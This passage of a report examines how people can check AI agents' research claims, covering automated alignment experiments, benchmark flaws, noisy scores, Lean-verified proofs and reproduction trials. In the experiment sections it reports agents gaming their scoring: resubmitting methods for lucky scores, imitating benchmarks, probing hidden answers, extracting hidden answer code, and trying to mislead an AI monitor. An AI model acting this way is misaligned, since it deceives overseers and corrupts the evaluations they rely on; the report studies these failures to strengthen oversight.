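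Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, wrote a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and submitted the trained model. A separate evaluator ran the benchmarks and returned the scores but not the test questions. The agent then tried another approach, and could see what the other four had tried and how well each attempt had worked.

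The evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result each method closed. If the untrained model scored 60 per cent on a benchmark and the trained one 80, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the evaluator combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have been 33 per cent.

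The agents couldn't prepare for the remaining tests. The researchers held out a benchmark for each failure and stored it where only the evaluator could read it. In an audit, another AI model invented new scenarios, talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns and graded its worst behaviour. Finally, the researchers applied the methods to larger models.

On all ten failures, the method with the best score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods that the researchers picked for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and beat the untrained model in the audit for almost every failure and conversation length. The researchers used the held-out results to pick those methods from the leading few, so the audit is the cleaner test. An AI model ran and graded it, but nobody had used its results to select anything. With this evidence, a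 reviewer could confirm that a method reduces deception on these tests without knowing how the method works.

Leaderboard scores were less informative among the better methods. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard and rated them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a method from the bottom 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement was between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, though the researchers warn that four methods per failure are too few to show that the gains level off.

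### The agents and 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. These participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which Chen's team implemented and trained with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capabilities.

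The researchers don't regard this as a direct comparison. The people submitted a design and never saw its score, while the agents revised theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The strongest researchers, with more time and better incentives, might have done better than this group. The result shows that trial and error with quick scoring beats a single careful guess, but not that the agents are better researchers. Another 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

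An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, while the people earned $150 an hour. If all five agents worked for the full 6.4 hours, they would cost about $130, while a human idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. These figures are for producing methods and leave out the graphics processors and the work of building the tests.

### What it took to make the score reliable

Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand, to confirm that the answer key was right and that the benchmark measured the intended behaviour. They accepted four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, so they read at least 2,000 items for the accepted benchmarks. One AI monitor read the code of every method before it ran, and another checked that the code matched a description the agent had written beforehand. A third searched the records of each run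 for cheating afterwards. A reviewer who looks only at the final score relies on all of these checks.

The researchers also tested what happens without one of these safeguards by having a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (minus 11.9 per cent). The researchers repeated the test with three larger teams on jailbreaks. Each team made good progress on its own benchmark, but almost none of that progress carried over to the others. A single benchmark score would therefore have been a poor basis for approving these methods.

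Another shortcut is to make a model refuse more requests. In a separate week-long experiment, twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best rejected method scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. It did better on nine of the ten failures, but it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved this fault. The researchers had foreseen this shortcut and written a check for it, but they could not have done so for a failure that no benchmark covers.

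The check on general capabilities was weak, as the researchers acknowledge. It rejected a method only if the model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With a few hundred questions per subject, it could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, yet all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance. But if the methods had no effect on this ability and the tests were independent, the probability of ten drops out of ten would be about 1 in 1,024. The tests share the same questions, so the true probability is higher, but together the drops suggest a real loss that the check missed. Detecting drops half as large would take about four times as many questions.

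The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an existing method so that random variation might raise its score. In ten it had built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI monitor that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, when a resubmission scored higher by chance, and none was among the methods the paper reports. The count excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

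### Agents that optimised a weak-to-strong metric

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gave the agents more freedom, and the agents found more ways to exploit the scoring. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained using only a weaker model's judgements. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

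Their metric, the "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with that training, a value of 0.5 means the strong model reaches 70 per cent.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

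The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers and balanced the data to eliminate obvious patterns, but the agents still exploited the scoring. On a set of maths problems, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the teacher. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best, and they worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one method, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

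Held-out tests caught less of this than one would expect. Such a test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on it. On maths and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also scored well on a separate set of harder problems, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns.

The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on other kinds of data. The best one worked on both maths and code, and the other worked on maths but not on code. They then tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it badly, but a reviewer at the company who had approved it on the small-scale result would have seen no measurable improvement.

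Wen and colleagues also make the most direct statement in favour of the claim. They say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing those solutions would have. They did not time this, so it is only an impression. It also concerns methods that people can still understand, and they expect methods that are harder to understand to appear if agents are trained only to raise scores.

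### Luck among many attempts

Suppose agents submit 150 equally good methods, and each measured score is the method's true quality plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 150 scores will be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 8 points better than it is.

In practice some methods are better than others. Suppose that true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the winner will score about 11 points above the average method, though on average only half of that lead is real.

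This error takes little work to correct. A reviewer can train the winning method again with fresh seeds and use only the new scores, which don't have this bias because they played no part in choosing the method. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that reruns its top few results on new seeds and reports their average. The best score can be far above the average. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, an agent's best of three runs scored 80.4, while its average was 30.75.

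Confirming a small gain takes many more runs. The number depends on the ratio of the gain to the standard deviation between seeds. A standard rule of thumb is that the old and new recipes each need a number of runs equal to about 16 divided by the square of that ratio. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of that size and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Gain, in standard deviations between seeds | Runs needed per arm | Chance that one run of each recipe favours the worse one |
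|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 43% |

In the training-recipe example, the agent reported a gain of two points on a coding benchmark. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of four points, confirming that gain takes about 128 training runs, while proposing it took one run of each recipe. A held-out test can show that the new model is better than the old one, but the company wants to know whether the recipe is better, and another seed could reverse the result. If the company has already measured the old recipe very precisely, 32 runs of the new one are enough. That is practical when a run takes 30 minutes, but nobody will train a company's largest model 32 times to check a two-point gain. The company has to test on smaller models and trust that the gain carries over, though it did not in Wen and colleagues' production trial.

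Systems that run many experiments usually check each gain less thoroughly. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents build on a shared best program. They adopt a change at once if its gain is well above the noise, and they repeat any smaller gain with a second seed. A change with no real effect has an even chance of beating a baseline that was scored at its true average, so it will beat that baseline twice in a row about a quarter of the time. The rule saves a lot of computing but lets through some changes that don't help, and later changes then build on them.

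A high score may also reflect one particular program more than the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write new programs for ideas whose selected programs had already scored well on 31 data-classification tasks. The selected programs outscored the new ones by about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy or the equivalent. The difference is small, and in one analysis a single task accounted for nearly all of it, but many machine-learning proposals claim gains of about this size.

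### Optimising against the same test

Fresh seeds don't help if the agent has fitted its method to the test questions. *cua-speedrun* (2026) asked a coding agent for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and could see its error on them. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A reviewer who looked only at the error on the first six models would have approved a method that did no better on the seventh.

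However, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found that research agents made mostly genuine progress even on tests they used many times. The researchers' explanation is that a successful strategy usually fits into a short description, such as a type of model and a training schedule, and a short description has no room for the peculiarities of the test. They suggest that a reviewer give this description to a fresh agent with no access to the test and see whether it reproduces the gain. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. So how far a reviewer can trust a reused test depends a lot on what the agent could see and what it was told to do.

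A higher average score can also hide a loss on some of the questions. Suppose 90 per cent of the test questions are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and a new method raises the score on the easy ones from 80 to 84 per cent but lowers it on the hard ones from 50 to 20. The average still rises from 77 to 77.6. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) argues that automated research is prone to this because, near a strong baseline, differences in the average are often no larger than the noise, while losses on particular groups of questions can be large. A reviewer can easily find such a loss by scoring each group separately, provided somebody has defined the right groups.

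### When the benchmark is wrong

The most widely used coding benchmarks turned out to have many faulty questions, although their makers had built them carefully. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had three software experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to select these 500.

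OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems, out of the 500, that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these had serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16 per cent of a benchmark that had already passed expert review. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, which means they had seen them in training.

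OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, and a separate review by AI agents under human supervision counted 200. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

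Some tests were too strict and rejected correct work, while others covered too little and accepted incomplete work. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 per cent of the tasks to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

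These three rounds of review involved more than 7,000 expert judgements. Running the tests on a model's answer takes very little effort by comparison. During the eight months before the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, anyone who read a score as a measure of coding ability was assuming the benchmark would pass a check that had not yet been done.

A score can also depend on a decision that no program can make, such as how to count cheating attempts. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours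 (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out means METR has no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

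### Faster training

Training time is a harder measure to dispute. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on nanochat, his program for training a small language model. The agent changed the program, trained the model for a few minutes and kept the change if the model's error went down. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes made training 11 per cent faster on a larger model.

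Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, so the agent found improvements he had missed. The confirming run applied all the changes to a model twice as deep and timed how long it took to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, which notes that this was not a controlled study. The search took two days and the confirming run less than two hours, so checking was much faster than producing. Measuring again on a different model also guards against gains that arose by luck in the 700 short experiments. But the run tested the 20 changes together, so it can't show which of them helped.

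In an April note, METR (2026) looked at a public contest to train a similar model to a fixed error on fixed hardware in the shortest time. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code changes, so another contributor with the same hardware can time it again. Four records name an AI agent together with a person. METR considers all four real improvements but none a deep idea. One of the agents noticed that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. The records don't show how many attempts failed, how much the people steered the agents, or whether a trick that works on a model with 124 million parameters will work on one a thousand times larger.

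Even before AI agents began proposing benchmark gains, researchers questioned whether such gains transfer. In 2018 Gábor Melis and colleagues showed that a carefully tuned older type of language model outperformed newer designs that had been published as improvements. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google re-implemented many published changes to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found that most did not meaningfully improve it.

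### Who pays for the check

The agents in these experiments mostly tried to improve scores on measures that people had chosen and built. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that never questioned its metric, partly because its designers allowed it to change only the training settings. People had to look at the results between runs to notice when the score was improving for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automatic audits can measure. They exclude the hard-to-supervise tasks discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), on which human judgement is itself unreliable.

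If a good measure exists, a weaker reviewer can check a stronger agent's claim about it with little effort. Building the measure takes the same work whether agents submit ten methods or 1,600, so the work per method becomes small as the number grows. But each submission also gives the agents more information about the test, so people eventually have to replace it. Wen and colleagues expect that designing such evaluations, rather than proposing and running ideas, will become the bottleneck in alignment research.

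## Proofs checked by machine

When agents optimise a score, people first have to build one they can trust, but mathematics already has an exact standard. A proof is correct if every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the assumptions mathematicians agree to start from. A computer can check this once somebody writes the proof out in enough detail, so mathematical proof is the clearest case in which checking is easier than producing.

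### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks such detailed proofs. OpenAI and mathematicians at Anthropic use one called Lean, together with Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users have built.

Suppose an author wants to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. She writes this statement in Lean's language, then a proof. One proof starts at n = 0, where the expression is 0, and shows that going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1). Either n or n + 1 is even, so the added amount is a multiple of 6. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by one of a short list of rules. If any step fails this test, the kernel rejects the proof.

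The reviewer has to trust the kernel but not the author. A person or an AI system may have found the proof by any method. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out that an error by whoever or whatever finds the proof can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. An author can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an extra axiom, but Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so the reviewer can detect both. The reviewer needs to understand the statement but doesn't have to follow the proof, let alone be able to find it.

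Repeated attempts don't make machine proof checking less reliable. A sound kernel will reject every attempted proof of a false statement, even if an AI system submits a million of them. By contrast, when agents submit 150 methods to a noisy benchmark, the best score overstates how well that method performs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its estimate. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand the proof.

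One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was the same as the expert-vetted statement already in Mathlib. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

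These checks would also have worked against a dishonest author. Lean files can run their own code, so a cheat could try to tamper with the program that checks them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the communities therefore exported the proof to an inert file, out of reach of any malicious code. A cheat could also prove a slightly different theorem under the right name, so the comparison with Mathlib's statement mattered. Benchmarks, repeated experiments and code review all give a dishonest author more room to cheat than these checks do.

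The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### The Kepler conjecture

Before proof assistants were practical for long arguments, mathematicians had to rely on referees. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids greengrocers use to stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

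Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He expected it to take about 20 years of work. The team finished in August 2014, and the paper describing the result has 22 authors. One part of the check took about 5,000 processor-hours to run.

Formal checking used to take more work than refereeing, because people first had to translate the proof into a formal language. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. At that rate, a 120-page research paper would take one person more than two years, and research papers are usually denser than textbooks. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that AI has changed this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a Navier–Stokes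 proof of about 120 pages.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose an agent claims that a training method brings the error below 1 per cent within ten steps. It writes this in Lean as "the smallest n for which the error after n steps is below 1 per cent is at most 10". In fact the error never falls below 5 per cent, so there is no such n. But Lean defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. Since 0 is at most 10, the theorem is true, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of a few lines even though the method doesn't work.

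Eigner and colleagues list this convention among the ways a formal statement can differ from the original. They also cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, relied mostly on AI systems to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements. Sometimes only the author can say what a sentence means. In Eigner and colleagues' own test, Lean refuted the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is exactly 0.37 and proved that it is 0.37 after rounding.

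Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) proves that no algorithm can resolve every such ambiguity. This is a worst-case result, like the undecidability of the halting problem, and people can often settle a particular statement. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists took about two weeks to satisfy themselves that the formal statement matched the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. This is good evidence that reviewers can approve work they could not have produced, provided the statement is short enough for them to examine.

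### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The company published a paper and a Lean version of the proof.

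Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper's proof and the Lean proof don't match. In one lemma (an intermediate result), the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean proof needs five, so the Lean lemma is weaker. For another bound, the Lean proof uses a different formula and argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

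This mismatch can arise because the AI keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and may repair or replace the original argument as it does so. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A reviewer can rely on the Lean proof to establish that the theorem is true, but she still has to check any lemma she plans to reuse from the written version.

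Mathematicians also disagree about how much the theorem matters. In OpenAI's theorem, a smooth external force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows such a force, but according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, many mathematicians care more about whether the breakdown can happen without one. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that it can. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released at the time, and nobody outside the team had reported checking it. On OpenAI's result, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and describes the institute's evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

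### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

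OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. The withdrawals probably explain why Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts.

Mathematicians have checked only part of the rest. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant; only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y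 cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has corrected further manuscripts whose faults invalidated their conclusions. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many unformalised results are correct.

At least one claim has since turned out to be true. A manuscript claimed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every nontrivial zero at 1/2, so Alpöge's theorem implies the claim. The theorem doesn't show that the manuscript's own argument is correct.

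The release shows how much reviewing Lean's kernel saves. For the results with Lean proofs, people mainly have to check the statements and decide whether they are interesting. For the others, a specialist has to read every argument, and more arguments are waiting than specialists can read soon.

### Which machine-learning proposals are theorems

Some proposals in machine-learning research make claims that a person or an AI system can prove, under certain assumptions.

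| Proposal | What a proof can establish | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of an existing calculation | It gives the same result for every input | Exact arithmetic, unless the proof includes rounding |
| A new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training | Its error falls at least as fast as a stated bound | Conditions on the training problem, such as convexity |
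| A low-level program | It meets its specification on every run | A correct specification, compiler and hardware |
| A change that "improves the model" | Nothing, until someone defines "improves" | |

A proof that a faster routine is equivalent to the original would let a reviewer accept it without retraining the model, but a proof about exact numbers doesn't account for how computers round. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁷ gives 10¹⁷ again. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets 0 for 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ but 1 for 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1, although the two formulas are equal on paper. Such differences are usually tiny, but the proof doesn't rule out a large one.

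Convergence bounds often rely on assumptions that are false for neural networks. Gradient descent improves a model by repeatedly moving its adjustable numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error function is convex (shaped like a bowl) and its slope changes at a rate of at most L, then with a step size of 1/L the error after k steps is at most LD²/(2k) above the minimum, where D is the starting distance from the best solution. With L = 1, D = 10 and k = 1,000, the gap is at most 0.05. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model, because its error function isn't convex.

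An optimiser can also be useful when a theorem about it is false. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the optimiser Adam with a convergence proof in 2015. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the proof and constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the best solution. Researchers kept using Adam because it trains neural networks well.

The claim "this training change improves the model" can't be formally proved until someone defines "improves" as a measurement. Even then, nobody knows a general way to prove a claim such as "the new recipe scores higher on this benchmark with this seed" with less work than training both models and comparing them. Current tools also can't prove much about the trained model itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, argued that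 even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification to be useful.

### The cost of the specification

To prove that a program is correct, somebody first has to write a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. A specification for sorting a list must require that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. If the author forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

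Critics argue that, for larger programs, writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program. The best-known evidence is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. Their main specification had about 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of program code. Design and programming took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including work on tools that other projects could reuse.

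AI systems can take over some of this work. In 2025 Ye and colleagues published VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent and a correct specification for 51.0 per cent, but a valid proof for only 3.6 per cent. So on these tasks, specifications were at least as hard for the model to write as code. Bursuc and colleagues, also in 2025, gave AI systems existing specifications. The systems wrote programs with valid proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27 per cent in Lean. These models are old by now, and the 17-hour formalisation suggests that AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. A person still has to read each specification that an AI system writes, because the kernel checks only that the proof is valid, not that the specification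 is right.

A machine-checked proof saves the reviewer work only if the specification is easier to judge than the program. This is clearly true for sorting, but not for a program that filters low-quality documents out of training data, because any exact definition of "low-quality" would be roughly the same list of rules as the program. A reviewer would learn little more from a proof that the program follows those rules than from reading them.

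## Trials of reproducing machine-learning results

Most machine-learning proposals rest on an experiment rather than a theorem, so a reviewer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's reported result has to repeat some of the work. She can do this in three ways, which differ in the resources they need and the errors they catch.

### Re-runs, rebuilds and robustness tests

In a re-run, the reviewer uses the original code, data and settings and checks whether she gets the same numbers. For the training recipe, she would run the agent's own scripts and see whether the coding score again rises by two points. This would expose a figure that the agent invented or took from an older version of the code.

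In a rebuild, an engineer who hasn't seen the agent's code writes new code from the written proposal. This catches bugs in the original code and gains that came from something the proposal left out. For example, if the gain came from a setting the agent changed without mentioning it, the rebuilt recipe won't reproduce the gain.

In a robustness test, the reviewer changes something that shouldn't matter if the claim is true, such as the seed, the benchmark or the size of the model.

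| Check | Main cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | The original computing and a few hours of a person's time | Invented or outdated numbers, missing files | Leaked test questions, weak baselines, scoring bugs |
| Rebuild | Days or weeks of expert work, plus the computing | Undescribed steps, bugs in the original code | Flaws in the design of the experiment |
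| Robustness test | Computing for every condition | Gains that depend on one seed, benchmark or model size | Failures under conditions nobody tried |

Even a re-run is often impossible. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, collected 188 code repositories that an automated research system had released with its reports. They could audit only 96, and for 79 of the others the datasets or trained models were unavailable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, 83 per cent of the work it covers disclosed code but only 38 per cent disclosed seeds and execution records. Without the seed, a reviewer whose re-run gives a slightly different number has to judge whether the difference is only noise.

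### A randomised trial with 103 teams

The best measurement of how much work a re-run takes and what errors it catches comes from social science. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven one-day events held in 2024 with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a published paper with its code and data and had seven hours to re-run selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness tests.

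The organisers assigned the teams at random to three groups. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken, among those that did | 82 | 93 | 180 |
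| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as human-only teams. The difference is statistically significant, though only barely in the simplest comparison (p = 0.049). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. The 37 per cent figure for AI-led teams is out of date, because those teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could not look at the files when ChatGPT got stuck.

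The trial also shows that a successful re-run reveals little about errors. Every event included two papers with coding errors the organisers already knew about. The organisers had reproduced the papers' selected results beforehand with only minimal adjustments, and nearly all the human-only teams reproduced them too. Finding errors was one of the teams' tasks, yet the average team across all three groups missed about 85 per cent of the known ones. The regression estimates imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78 per cent.

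In social science, re-running a study still takes far less time than writing the paper. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce a study in ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the data editors of the American Economic Association. But AI systems have made some papers much cheaper to produce. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that one system, The AI Scientist, produces papers for about $15 each, and that another, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. The human-only teams in Brodeur and colleagues' study had 2.8 members on average, so each successful re-run took almost four person-hours. At that rate, re-running FARS's 100 papers would take about 380 person-hours, more than the 228 hours FARS took to write them. The comparison is rough, since the AI-written papers may contain smaller experiments.

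### Machines that reproduce papers

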